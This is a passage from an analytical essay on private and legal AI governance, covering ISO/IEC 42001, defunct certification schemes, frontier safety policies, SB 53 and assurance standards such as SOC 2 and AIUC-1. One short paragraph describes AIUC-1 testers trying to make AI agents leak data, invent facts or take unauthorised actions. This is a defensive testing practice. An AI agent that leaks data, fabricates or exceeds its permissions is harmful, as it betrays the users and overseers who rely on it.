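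But the auditor would not normally test the software independently, and ISO/IEC 42001 sets no limit on the gap between the rates at which the software recommends men and women. Hollin could set its own limit at five percentage points while a competitor set one at fifteen. An auditor might question the competitor's justification, but both companies could be certified. The industry code that Hollin signed is stricter in this respect because it specifies a maximum gap.

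For the most capable AI models, the standard also does not list dangerous capabilities that a developer must test for, or set a level of risk at which the developer must withhold a model. Two developers with the same test results could make opposite decisions about a release and both keep their certificates, because a certificate is evidence of a process for making such decisions rather than of a model's safety.

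ISO/IEC 42006, the 2025 standard for certifiers, addresses the quality of audits by adding AI requirements to the general rules for bodies that certify management systems, including what their auditors need to know. This should make it harder for a certifier with no expertise in AI to issue accredited certificates. It does not change who pays the auditor, and it cannot make up for the lack of performance levels in ISO/IEC 42001, because auditors can only check a company against what that standard requires.

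### Who holds the AI certificate?

ISO's 2024 survey did not count ISO/IEC 42001 certificates, so most of the evidence on who holds them comes from company announcements. These announcements leave out certified firms that did not seek publicity, and they can't show how many certificates exist.

Some certificate holders develop or sell widely used AI systems. Microsoft has a certificate that covers its 365 Copilot assistant. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, announced its certificate in January 2025, two months after Amazon's cloud business did. Both of those certificates came before ISO/IEC 42006.

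Many other certificate holders mainly apply AI or advise on it. KPMG (2025) announced that the international body of its accounting and consulting network had obtained a certificate, after member firms in Australia, Spain, India and the United States had done so. Loyalty Juggernaut (2026), which sells software for customer loyalty schemes, has a certificate for the system it uses to govern its AI agents. A company that builds its product on another firm's model can be certified for how it manages that product, but the certificate does not cover how the other firm trained the model, so buyers need to read the certificate's scope.

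Some companies seem to expect customers to ask for the certificate. Airship (2026), which sells marketing software, said its certificate would help clients "streamline procurement". ISO 9000 spread partly because it saved suppliers from separate audits by each customer, and AI suppliers may hope for the same. But a seller's announcement does not show that buyers require the certificate. Buyers may also accept alternatives such as a SOC 2 report on security or the newer AIUC-1 standard for AI agents.

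The law may also create demand. The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems, including hiring software like Hollin's, to have a quality management system. A provider that follows a "harmonised" European standard can be presumed to meet the legal requirements which that standard covers, once the European Commission has published a reference to the standard in the EU's Official Journal.

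ISO/IEC 42001 helps an organisation manage AI in line with its own objectives, whereas the EU AI Act is meant to protect people's health, safety and fundamental rights. The European standards bodies therefore drafted a separate standard for quality management under the Act, EN 18286, and opened it for public comment in October 2025. A company with an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate will already have some of the necessary procedures, but the certificate alone does not give it the legal presumption of conformity with the Act. European law helped to make ISO 9000 a condition of doing business, but for AI it may favour EN 18286 over ISO/IEC 42001.

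## Why do most schemes come to nothing?

FSC, Fairtrade and the ISO standards have lasted for decades, so they are poor guides to why private frameworks fail. Schleifer and Bloomfield (2015), in *When institutions fail*, point out that research on private governance has concentrated on its most robust and successful cases. A feature that all the survivors share explains little if the failures had it too. For example, FSC has outside audits and campaigners among its members, but a flower label that collapsed in 2011 had both too.

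Schleifer and Bloomfield examined the Flower Label Program and the Marine Aquarium Council, a certification scheme for aquarium fish. They argue that a scheme can fail when it loses legitimacy and, with it, the resources and skills it needs to operate. In their account, a hostile environment and clumsy attempts to win support both contributed.

### The Marine Aquarium Council

Saltwater aquariums depend mainly on wild animals from tropical reefs. *Managing the marine aquarium trade* (Shuman, Hodgson and Ambrose) values imports at $200–330 million a year, with 80% of the trade going from the Philippines and Indonesia to the United States. Many collectors stun fish with cyanide, which can kill other species, and then break up the reef to reach fish stuck in crevices.

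The Council began in 1998 as a private American non-profit. It promised buyers that a certified animal came from a well-managed reef and had received proper care on the way to the shop. Traders could hope for higher prices and fewer fish deaths. Its standards covered the whole chain "from reef to retail", so, as with FSC wood, an animal could be sold as certified only if every collector, exporter, importer and shop that handled it was certified.

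The Marine Aquarium Council's certification scheme appeared to have strong support at first. In an early presentation, the council reported that more than 90 companies from 17 countries had signed up to seek certification as soon as possible, and that it had a five-year plan to cover its own costs. Certification started in 2001. Five years later, SPREP, the Pacific islands' intergovernmental environment body, still described the scheme as a pilot.

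*Certification as a Conservation Tool in the Marine Aquarium Trade* (Amos and Claussen, 2009) shows how few fish could stay certified from reef to customer. Of 28 exporters that bought from collectors in northern Bali and other leading areas, six were certified, and only four of those sold to certified importers. None of the four kept certified fish fully separate from the rest. If the same share of firms, about 21%, were certified at each of three stages (exporter, importer and shop), and fish moved among firms at random, only about 1% of fish from a certified reef would reach a customer still certified. Certified firms could raise that share by trading with each other, but existing business relationships often prevented it.

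Exporters also had little reason to try. They made money by offering the right mix of species, and there were too few certified fish to fill an order. Certified fish generally fetched no higher price, and traders saw no clear difference in quality.

The Council's partners then withdrew:

- **2004:** The International Finance Corporation (IFC), the World Bank's arm for private business, prepared to fund a large project in the Philippines and Indonesia. IFC's *Summary of Proposed Investment* (2004) named two partners for the Council, one of which was Reef Check, a non-profit group that surveys reefs. The project had a budget of about $7.4 million, and IFC's *Summary of Advisory Services Project Information* (2009) gives its goal as transforming at least 17% of the world's marine aquarium industry.
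- **January 2008:** Reef Check stopped supporting the certification programme "due to its failure", as its director wrote in Hodgson (2008), *Coral and Fish for Sale*. Hodgson had earlier co-written the hopeful article with Shuman and Ambrose.
- **2009:** IFC cancelled the grant. According to a status update from the World Bank (2009), which an aquarium hobbyists' website reproduced, an independent review had found no meaningful progress towards a lasting certification system. The update also blamed the Council's management of money and partners.

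The Council thus lost its main source of scientific expertise first and its largest project soon afterwards, which fits Schleifer and Bloomfield's argument well.

### Bad conditions or bad choices?

Amos and Claussen concluded that neither the Philippines nor Indonesia had the conditions for effective certification, though they did not evaluate the Council itself. The trade involved more than 1,000 species of fish, and nobody had the data to set safe catch limits. Up to 80% of collectors travelled from reef to reef, and villages had little legal power to keep them out. Outsiders could therefore overfish a certified village's reef even if the village kept to its own limit.

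Schleifer and Bloomfield's later article, *Tracing Failure of Coral Reef Protection in Nonstate Market-Driven Governance* (2017), argues that these conditions don't fully explain the failure, because a scheme's strategic decisions partly shape the conditions it works in. Early decisions also make some later ones hard to avoid. The article describes "mission creep" at the Council and a "vicious cycle" that ended in its failure.

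A comparison with the Marine Stewardship Council, the scheme for food fisheries, supports them. The Marine Stewardship Council mostly assesses fisheries that already have managers, catch limits and monitoring. The Marine Aquarium Council chose to work where these did not exist, so it and its partners had to train collectors, survey reefs and write management plans. Amos and Claussen thought this went far beyond a standard-setter's proper job and could undermine the council's independence, since it would be certifying arrangements it had created. The work was also hard to finish, because collectors' record-keeping got worse when project staff left a site. Each new site therefore added to the need for outside money.

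Still, the Council had good reason to go where it did, because collectors were damaging reefs there. It might have lasted longer if it had started with well-run reefs, much as FSC grew mostly in well-run forests, but it would have had less to improve. The conditions that help a scheme survive may also limit its effect.

The evidence on bad management is less reliable. People in the industry interviewed for *Assessing the Opportunities and Challenges of Creating a Sustainability Certification* blamed the failure on poor leadership, neglect of stakeholders' needs and misguided decisions about the programme's design. But traders and funders both had an interest in blaming the Council, and we can't test whether better managers would have prevented the failure.

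More generally, Auld argues that every certification scheme has to decide early on its scope (the problems its rules cover) and its domain (the businesses they apply to). Specialising helps a scheme build expertise, but it makes problems that cross the boundary harder to solve. Auld's examples include single-crop schemes, which neglect the benefits to farmers of growing several crops.

The Marine Aquarium Council did not cover the food fisheries that often caught the same species on the same reefs. Limiting aquarium collectors achieved little if other fishermen could take the rest. The council also tried to cover so much of the supply chain that it had to persuade everyone from divers to pet shops.

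### The Flower Label Program

The Flower Label Program achieved more. According to Eine Welt Netzwerk Bayern's *Das Flower Label Program in der Schnittblumenproduktion*, German campaign groups and trade unions signed a contract with flower growers and traders in January 1999. Growers who wanted the label had to allow unions, pay a living wage, use fewer pesticides and employ no child or forced labour. Ecolabel Index's *Flower Label Program (FLP)* says an independent organisation verified that growers met these requirements.

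In IG BAU's *Blumengütesiegel Flower Label Program (FLP) vor dem Aus* (2012), the union and the campaign groups said that the label had improved conditions for about 20,000 plantation workers, with gains such as permanent contracts and maternity protection. They were not neutral, because they had helped to run the scheme, but they were also announcing that they were leaving it, which gave them less reason to overstate its benefits.

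During 2011, many farms left the scheme or lost their certificates. The scheme could no longer cover its costs and closed its offices in Cologne and Quito. The campaigners and unions proposed moving it into Fairtrade, but could not persuade the growers and traders. On 31 December, four campaign groups and IG BAU gave up their membership. They warned that companies could go on advertising with the label even though nobody was checking the farms.

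Perishable News' *Sustainable German Flower Label Program Faces Disaster* suggests that the label lost the support it needed when the campaigners left. But the offices had already closed by then, so the financial trouble came first. The article also says florists were unenthusiastic about promoting the label. This may have mattered more, because a single florist buys too few flowers to make demands of a plantation in Ecuador. Supermarket chains buy enough, and German supermarkets were already selling Fairtrade flowers.

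Fair Flowers Fair Plants, another flower label, had similar trouble. It had a stable group of growers and the support of many florists and garden centres, but its board admitted that its market share was too small. Perishable News' *Fair Flowers Fair Plants Label To Be Marketed With Extra Strength* reports that the label handed its marketing and operations to a larger certification organisation. Fairtrade's advantage over both labels was probably its access to large retailers.

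### The Safe Face Pledge

AI has had short-lived schemes too. On 11 December 2018, the Algorithmic Justice League, a campaign group, launched the Safe Face Pledge with a research centre at Georgetown Law. The League's founder, Joy Buolamwini, had found that commercial face-analysis systems misclassified dark-skinned women up to 35% of the time. The League's announcement, *Campaign launched to prevent facial recognition software vendors and clients from selling* (2018), urged eight organisations to sign, including Microsoft, IBM, Google and Amazon, which was then selling its facial recognition system to police departments.

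The pledge was much more specific than most AI principles. Under the text of the Algorithmic Justice League's *Safe Face Pledge*, signatories agreed to:

- refuse to supply systems that identify targets where someone may use lethal force;
- refuse to sell to police for criminal law enforcement unless a legislature had considered the potential harms and explicitly authorised the use;
- submit their products to outside accuracy tests where these existed;
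- write the restrictions into customers' contracts, and require customers who broke them to stop using the technology.

Outsiders could therefore test a signatory's software but had no comparable way to examine its sales. A company only had to publish, within six months, its own statement on how it was complying with the pledge as a whole.

Three companies, Simprints, Yoti and Robbie.AI, signed at the launch. None was among the eight that the campaign had named, and the pledge's website lists no later signatories. The website describes their businesses as biometrics for international development, a digital identity system and real-time facial analysis. If they had few police or military customers, they lost little business by accepting the bans. The pledge did have moral support from more than a dozen academics and organisations, who endorsed it as "champions".

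In May 2019, Buolamwini (2019) told Congress that facial recognition was expanding rapidly with little or no formal oversight. The Algorithmic Justice League and Georgetown closed the pledge in February 2021, a little over two years after its launch. They gave no reason on its website, so any explanation is partly guesswork.

The supply-chain theory probably explains the low uptake. A timber company that followed FSC's rules kept its large customers, but a vendor that signed the Safe Face Pledge had to turn customers away, and competitors that hadn't signed could take those sales. The campaigners had no large buyer to make up for the lost business. When the pledge began, Buolamwini was already calling for federal regulation, which would have put competing vendors under the same restriction.

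### Does reading a code change decisions?

Professional codes require less than the pledge did, because members usually only have to read and apply them. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a large society for computing professionals, updated its code of ethics in 2018 for the first time since 1992. *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill, 2018) tested whether the code affected what software developers said they would do.

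The researchers recruited 63 software engineering students and 105 American professionals with at least five years' experience, and asked them to imagine that they had just joined a company as lead developer. About half, chosen at random, were told that the company's culture was based on the ACM code, and saw a short version with a link to the full text. The others were told only that the culture was based on strong ethical standards. Everyone then chose between two actions, or "unsure", in 11 situations involving user data, honesty to customers, code quality and similar issues.

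The answers did not differ significantly in any of the 11 situations, among either students or professionals. One situation resembled the Volkswagen scandal, in which software hid a car's emissions during official tests. Of the 49 professionals who had seen the code, 21 said they would write such software, as did 21 of the 56 who had not.

This result is weaker evidence against codes than it may seem. With only about 50 professionals in each group, the study could easily have missed a difference of 20 percentage points on any one question. The control group had also heard that the company valued ethics, so the experiment measured only what the code added to that message. The researchers favoured situations that had divided opinion in a pilot, and general principles may give the least guidance in such cases. Participants reported what they intended to do, and nobody at the imaginary company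 would have enforced the code, so the experiment tested whether the text persuades people and provides little evidence about codes that employers enforce.

Earlier research on codes of ethics has had mixed results. McNamara and colleagues cite six studies in other fields that found fewer unethical decisions where there was a code, and two that found no significant effect. They modelled their own experiment on one of those two. Another study found that codes did little to stop staff from misusing computers.

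Concrete examples may work better than principles. None of the 19 students who mentioned the Volkswagen scandal said they would write the cheating software, compared with 12 of the other 44. But the researchers did not assign anyone to read about the scandal, and students who follow such news may already care more about ethics.

### Which causes hold up?

People tend to blame a framework's failure on vague wording, a lack of buyers who can refuse to deal with violators, a lack of checks on compliance, costs without reward, or competition. The table compares the three defunct schemes with FSC, because a problem that FSC has survived cannot be enough by itself to end a scheme.

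| Possible cause | Marine Aquarium Council | Flower Label Program | Safe Face Pledge | FSC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vague wording | No | No | Mostly no | In part |
| No powerful buyer insisting on it | Yes | Probably | Yes | No |
| No outside check | No | No | Mostly | No |
| Costs without reward | Yes | Probably | Yes, for sellers to police | For some forest owners |
| Strong rival | No | Yes | Unclear | Yes |

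The lack of a powerful buyer best distinguishes the failed schemes from FSC. This explanation is closely tied to the problem of costs without reward, since keeping an important customer is a reward. The many lapsed FSC certificates in Mexico also support it.

Outside audits did not save the aquarium and flower schemes. In the signalling model, an audit protects the value of a certificate that buyers already want. An aquarium exporter gained almost nothing from a certificate, so a stricter auditor would only have raised the cost of holding one. Competition between schemes does not explain much either. The Marine Aquarium Council failed although it had no prominent competitor, and FSC kept growing alongside a larger one.

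Vague wording is the most common complaint about AI principles. *Ethical governance of artificial intelligence for defence* (Blanchard, Thomas and Taddeo, 2024) cites critics who find them too abstract to guide the design of a system, including one who calls them "toothless". Yet the three defunct schemes had fairly precise rules. The paper also compares AI principles with constitutional principles, which can conflict in particular cases in ways that the text alone cannot resolve. Constitutions still bind governments, largely because courts decide what the words require. Vagueness is probably most damaging when nobody has both the job of interpreting a principle and the power to make that interpretation binding.

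Three failures are too few to rank the causes with confidence, and they are unusual because somebody documented how they ended. Many of the AI principles in the inventories have no members, auditors or offices to lose, so companies can start ignoring them without anyone noticing.

### What a failed framework can leave behind

Some defenders of codes would say that obedience is the wrong test. According to an article in Communications of the ACM, the 2018 revision of the ACM code replaced "moral imperatives" with "ethical principles" to make clear that the code guides deliberation and is not a set of rules to follow unthinkingly. Emerson Murphy-Hill, one of the researchers behind the null result, still told NC State (2018) that keeping the code up to date was admirable. A shared vocabulary can help engineers explain an objection to a manager or give them a reason to refuse an order. An experiment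 in which people answer a questionnaire on their own would not detect either benefit.

The argument is reasonable, but people can use it to defend almost any document, because nearly every set of principles contains words that somebody might use. It would be more convincing if researchers could trace a framework's terms into later contracts, laws or design decisions, and show that people would not have used those terms without the framework.

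The Marine Aquarium Council left more concrete results. Hodgson reports that Reef Check's methods for monitoring collection sites contributed to management plans in Fiji, Indonesia and the Philippines, and that work on the aquarium trade helped persuade governments to create protected areas. Reef Check kept promoting parts of the programme to the trade after giving up on the certificate.

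## Which private AI frameworks have gained authority, and how?

A few private AI frameworks have become hard for companies to ignore. Governments turned some into law, large customers required suppliers to follow others, and engineers adopted others in their routine work. The evidence is strongest for frameworks that became law. But the new laws mostly require AI developers to publish safety rules and follow them, and let the developers decide how strict those rules are.

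### Three ways to use private rules

In 2022, Auld, Casovan and colleagues distinguished three "pathways" that companies and campaign groups take when they use private rules in their dealings with governments:

- **Oppose and fend off:** they set up private rules to keep the state from intervening.
- **Engage and push:** they use private rules to get the state to adopt particular ones.
- **Lead and inspire:** they use private rules to show what regulation could look like, which gives the state a blueprint.

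Ashley Casovan, Benjamin Faveri and their two co-authors thought that "engage and push" best described AI ethics standards at the time, and that it might favour the earliest standards because later rules tend to build on what already exists. The Responsible AI Institute's *RAI Institute is published in the Journal of European Public Policy!* gives examples, including the Toronto Declaration, in which Amnesty International and Access Now pressed governments and companies to address AI's risks together, and the institute's own work on a certification programme. Casovan and Faveri worked at the institute, as the article discloses. Their employer stood to gain if governments took up early private standards, so the claim is worth checking against later events.

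Auld and colleagues also named three sources of instability that they expected to keep producing new private frameworks. Growing demands for regulation could lead companies to resist laws they expect to be costly. A prominent AI failure could change which problems people want private schemes to solve. Industries, professions and governments could also write their own rules because general ones don't suit them.

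The pathways can be hard to tell apart because they depend on motives. A company can publish a safety policy as a model for legislators and later cite it as a reason not to legislate. The pathways also describe dealings with governments, so they explain little about how a framework gains authority through customers.

### From one company's policy to law

Frontier safety frameworks did not exist in 2022, so they are a fair test of these ideas. Each is a published policy in which a developer states which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do when it finds them. Anthropic published the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023.

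Anthropic's policy relied on "if-then" commitments. If a model became capable enough to help people make biological weapons, for example, the company would have to introduce stricter safeguards against misuse and theft of the model. If it could not introduce them in time, it would pause development and deployment.

Anthropic (2026) says it hoped other companies would adopt similar policies, and that these would become industry standards or inform laws. This is close to "lead and inspire". The company later also engaged and pushed by endorsing a California bill that made such policies compulsory.

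Anthropic says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, promising to publish such frameworks and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below the thresholds they had set. Williams and Freund report in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that eleven companies besides Anthropic had adopted frameworks by early 2026.

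Governments then took up the idea. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks. Independent experts drafted a Code of Practice for the European Commission, and its safety and security chapter explains how developers can do this. Signing the code is voluntary, but a developer that doesn't sign must still comply with the Act and show in some other way that it does.

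The code mixes public and private rule-making in an unusual way. According to Hennessy and Mügge, the EU has strong reasons to delegate the detailed technical rules in AI standards to private bodies, but the details are so political that it wants to keep control of them. In Green's terms, Anthropic's policy began as entrepreneurial authority, because no government had asked for it, while the EU's approach is closer to delegation.

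California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. Its two main duties, according to an analysis by the California Legislature, are that large developers must write, publish, implement and comply with a safety framework, and that developers must publish a transparency report before deploying a new or substantially modified frontier model. The law firm Morrison Foerster (2025) adds that large developers must review their frameworks at least once a year and that the state's Attorney General can seek civil penalties. The maximum is $1 million per violation, according to Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*.

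The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* notes that Governor Gavin Newsom called the law a blueprint for other states. New York's similar RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports that developers with annual revenue above $500 million will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. The penalty for a first violation can be up to $1 million.

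The order of events suggests that company frameworks influenced these laws, and Williams and Freund call the frameworks a foundation for regulation. But California's legislators might have decided to require published safety plans without them. In 2024, Newsom vetoed a broader bill, SB 1047, and set up a working group on frontier models. According to a California Assembly analysis, SB 53 was meant to carry out that group's recommendations. The group could have recommended published safety plans even if no company had written one. The company frameworks did at least make the requirement look feasible, because several developers were already meeting it.

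### What the laws leave to companies

SB 53 gives a framework authority by requiring the developer to comply with it. Since 2026, a developer that ignores its own framework has risked a penalty, on top of the existing risk of criticism and perhaps lost customers.

But the developer still writes the framework. If a similar law applied to Hollin, the hypothetical seller of hiring software, the company could comply more easily by raising its own limit on the gap between men and women. A law like this gives companies a reason to promise less, because the state can punish them for breaking a demanding promise, and they can legally make a modest one instead.

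Anthropic now keeps separate documents for legal compliance and voluntary commitments. It said that a new Frontier Compliance Framework would meet the requirements of SB 53 and other laws, while the Responsible Scaling Policy would remain voluntary and could go beyond them. The separation lets the company set ambitious goals without legal risk, and change them without altering the document it is legally required to follow.

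California also left out third-party audits. An earlier version of SB 53, as summarised by LegiPlex, required them every year, but the final law relies on developers' own reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General. Illinois has since passed a law that does require audits. California's penalties are probably too light to make up for the lack of them. A fine of $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company that earns $500 million, and the largest developers earn far more. Bad publicity may well deter them more than the fine.

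SB 53 also does not set a level of risk at which a developer must hold back a model, although the companies at Seoul had promised to hold models back in extreme cases. The law made compulsory what leading developers could most easily do. Anthropic described the required disclosures as achievable practices that responsible developers already followed. FSC certificates also spread most where they required the least change.

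### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause in February 2026, when it rewrote the Responsible Scaling Policy. It said that its tests often could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold, and that governments had moved slowly. It also said that one company acting alone probably could not achieve some of the strongest safeguards, such as protecting a model against theft by the most capable states.

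The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) adds the argument that if one developer pauses while others continue, the least careful developers will set the pace and the one that paused will lose its ability to do safety research. The policy therefore separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic's existing protections against chemical and biological misuse are in the first group, while security against theft by state-backed attackers is mostly in the second.

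Williams and Freund worried that the change made Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks, and that other companies would use it as an excuse to weaken their own policies. But on balance they preferred an honest statement of limits to a promise the company would not keep. They also pointed out that the old promise was weaker than it looked, because a footnote had allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to cross the same threshold without equivalent ones. Many outsiders who followed the matter closely were harsher and thought Anthropic had broken its commitments, according to thezvi in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*.

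The promise to pause had no real authority by Bernstein's strict standard, because Anthropic removed the promise before having to obey it. Other parts of the policy did affect the company's actions. Anthropic says the policy pushed it to develop better filters to block help with chemical and biological weapons, and it activated the required safeguards in May 2025. Anthropic (2026) also lists some lapses in the policy's first year, including a round of tests that finished three days late. The next version of the policy extended the interval between tests from three months to six. These are the company's own accounts, and it might have built similar filters without a policy.

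In November 2026, Anthropic reached one of the policy's remaining thresholds, which concerns AI that speeds up AI research. Anthropic treats it as met if, among other conditions, it observes or expects AI capabilities to improve twice as fast as they would without AI's help. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a 10 November filing in which the company told prospective investors it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models.

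It was unclear exactly when this happened. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had seen a private version of Anthropic's report. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold by mid-July, though Zinner notes that most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking it had not. Outsiders cannot easily settle the matter because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses.

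No court or similar body interprets the policy, so the company that has to follow it also decides when it applies. Outside reviewers can publicly disagree with the company's decisions but can't overrule them.

At this threshold, Anthropic plans to keep central records of all critical AI development, run ambitious security research, test its models systematically for harmful tendencies and publish the findings, subject to outside review. The listed measures do not include a pause, but on 30 November the company announced that it had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*).

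The pause may reduce risk, but it is weak evidence for the policy's authority. Anthropic had stated in April that it remained free to pause even when the policy did not require it, so it is equally free to resume. This is a little like Hollin's chief engineer, who ran every test because she wanted to. A defender of the policy could reply that years of working under it made it easier for the company to consider a pause, which is possible but hard to check from outside.

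### Other developers' frameworks

Other leading developers have also loosened their promises. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, had seven outside experts grade nine companies for its *AI Safety Index* (2026), using evidence collected up to 3 June 2026. Five had published safety frameworks: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. All except xAI had weakened or abandoned pledges to pause.

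Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai had signed relevant commitments but had not published a framework. Signing raised their grades for safety frameworks slightly, though one reviewer dismissed the commitments as generic.

The reviewers found similar weaknesses in most of the published frameworks:

- Few thresholds were numerical, so outsiders could not tell what evidence would trigger stronger safeguards.
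- OpenAI's leaders could override its internal safety advisory group.
- xAI had no procedure that linked a crossed threshold to a decision about release.
- Almost no company obtained a truly independent review of its safety tests.

Several developers also reserve the right to relax their rules if competitors do not follow similar ones. If two companies each promise to pause only when the other does, both can keep their promise while neither pauses. As with the Safe Face Pledge, a law that applied to every competitor would solve this problem, but only within one country.

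The index's reviewers relied mainly on public documents and on answers from five companies, and could not verify what companies told them. One indicator is whether a company has endorsed a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe, so the overall grades partly reflect a particular view of AI policy. The finding about pauses is more reliable than the grades, because anyone can compare the old and new versions of a policy.

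The Future of Life Institute also found that companies published fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached in the United States and Europe. The laws probably contributed to the extra disclosure, but the index can't show whether they were also why companies promised less about pausing.

The same framework can fit more than one of the three pathways. The index reports that leaders at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI made reassuring statements about safety that did not match their companies' commercial conduct or positions on legislation. A company can apparently have a framework that began as a blueprint for laws and still resist such laws. Even so, Auld and colleagues' suggestion about first movers has held up fairly well. The first company to publish a framework set a format that others copied and governments later required.

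### Buyers and insurers

The International Chamber of Commerce paper *AI governance and standards* (2025) lists procurement requirements as one of the soft-law tools for governing AI. Such requirements can bind companies without a law, as when buyers require software suppliers to provide security reports.

The best known is SOC 2, which the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants created. An independent accounting firm examines how a supplier protects its systems and its customers' data. Every SOC 2 report covers security, and the supplier can add availability, accurate processing, confidentiality and privacy. For a Type 1 report, the auditor assesses whether the supplier's controls are well designed on a given date. For a Type 2 report, the auditor also tests whether the controls worked over a period, usually several months or a year, and lists any failures.

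Security and purchasing staff at companies commonly ask software suppliers for a SOC 2 report before signing a contract. A supplier can give the same report to many customers, as with an ISO 9000 certificate. No general law requires a report, but a supplier without one can find it hard to sell to large companies.

However, SOC 2 is not an AI ethics framework. Hollin could get an excellent report for protecting applicants' data while its software kept favouring men. Buyers have a direct interest in security because they may be harmed if a supplier leaks their data. When hiring software treats people unfairly, most of the harm falls on rejected applicants, who have no part in the purchase. An employer may fear a lawsuit, but it has less reason to insist on a thorough test.

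An American start-up, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, introduced the AIUC-1 standard in 2025 to extend this kind of assurance to AI agents, which carry out tasks such as answering customers or issuing refunds with little supervision. The standard covers data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and effects on society. An outside auditor reviews the supplier's controls, and testers try to make the agent leak data, invent facts or take unauthorised actions. Testers repeat the technical tests at least every three months because an agent can behave differently whenever its supplier changes the underlying model.

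AIUC-1 tests the product, whereas an ISO/IEC 42001 audit examines how the supplier manages its work. AIUC-1 is aimed at companies that buy AI agents and insurers deciding whether to cover them.

Insurance could give the standard some authority, though perhaps not by itself. Suppose one of Hollin's agents has a 4% chance each year of causing a $1 million claim. An insurer would expect to pay out $40,000 a year. If the tests showed that the chance was only 1%, the expected payout would fall to $10,000, and the insurer could reduce Hollin's premium by up to $30,000. But if certification cost $50,000 a year, the saving alone would not cover it. Hollin would also need customers that preferred certified agents, or that refused to buy from a supplier without insurance.

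Insurers have good reason to want accurate tests, because they pay when a test misses a fault. But AI agents are new, so insurers have few past claims to show which test results predict losses. Until they have more claims data, they may offer only small discounts.

So far, there is little public evidence that many buyers or insurers insist on AIUC-1. The clearest sign of buyers' interest in AI safety rules concerns a law, SB 53. The law firm Fisher Phillips advises employers to ask AI suppliers about compliance with SB 53, and expects suppliers to repeat the law's disclosures in their own documents. This advice does not show what buyers do, but if they follow it, a law that directly covers only a few developers could affect many contracts.

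### Professional practice

A profession can also give a framework authority if its members come to see following it as part of doing their job properly. IEEE, the engineers' association, has tried to do this with a series of standards on AI ethics.

IEEE-USA, the association's American arm, recommends IEEE's standard on algorithmic bias as a guide to fair development. For transparency, it suggests a System Transparency Assessment for existing systems and a System Transparency Specification to set requirements before anyone builds or buys a system. IEEE's CertifAIEd programme evaluates companies and gives successful applicants a certification mark. Electronic Specifier's *How do you standardise AI ethics?* reports that the programme draws on four pillars, including accountability.

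IEEE's AI ethics standards are much more specific than most principles, but there is little sign that companies feel bound by them. IEEE cannot stop an engineer from working, since most software jobs require no licence. Large technology companies had already declined to implement its earlier guidelines. The transparency specification may gain more authority than the rest, because a buyer could copy it into a contract and refuse a system that did not meet it.

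Model cards have spread further. In 2019, researchers, most of them at Google, proposed that developers publish a short document with each trained model describing the model's intended uses, how the developer had tested it and how well it worked for different groups of people. A card for Hollin's software might show that it was less accurate for applicants over 50. Leading developers now publish longer versions, often called system cards, when they release major models.

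A model card takes little work to produce, because the developer has usually run most of the tests already. It also doesn't require anyone to withhold a model or turn away a customer. This probably helps explain why model cards became common while the Safe Face Pledge attracted three signatories.

Model cards gained authority first as a professional convention and then, for frontier developers, as a legal duty. SB 53 requires these developers to publish a transparency report that contains some of the same information as a system card, and Anthropic counts detailed system cards among the practices that the law made mandatory.

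The convention influences whether developers publish a model card more than what they put in it. Developers choose most of the tests and describe the results themselves, so a reader who sees only the card may not know which tests they left out. The safety index's reviewers found that Google DeepMind's model cards gave somewhat less detail than the reports of its closest rivals.

Employees may be another source of pressure. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), describes asking the company's recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice had attracted them. Amodei writes that those companies then almost always become more interested in the practice. Skilled researchers are scarce, so developers could find it hard to do without them, as timber producers did with Home Depot. But this is one executive's account of a strategy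 that reflects well on the company. Amodei also calls for legislation on risk assessment, testing and audits, which suggests that recruits' preferences have not been enough.

### How the frameworks compare

The table applies the four tests to six frameworks. It lists voluntary frontier policies separately from the frameworks that SB 53 requires, because only the required ones are backed by a legal penalty.

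| Framework | Uptake | Compliance | Authority | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary frontier safety policies | Twelve companies by early 2026 | Partial, and mostly self-reported | Weak, since companies can rewrite them | Some new safeguards, but unknown effect on harm |
| Frameworks required by SB 53 | Compulsory for large developers | Too early to judge | Strong on publishing and following a framework, weak on how strict it is | Unknown |
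| SOC 2 | Common among business software suppliers | Outside accountants check it | Strong where large buyers insist | Concerns data security more than AI ethics |
| AIUC-1 | Limited public evidence | Outsiders test certified agents | Possible, but not yet shown | Unknown |
| IEEE's ethics standards | Limited public evidence | Unknown | Weak | Unknown |
| Model cards | Common among leading developers | Uneven in detail | Moderate, and stronger where the law requires similar reports | Unknown |

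Law is the best-supported route to authority for AI-specific frameworks. Customer demand can be just as effective, but SOC 2, the clearest example, covers a risk that customers themselves bear. Professional practice has made model cards common but hasn't given engineers much power over companies that publish poor ones.

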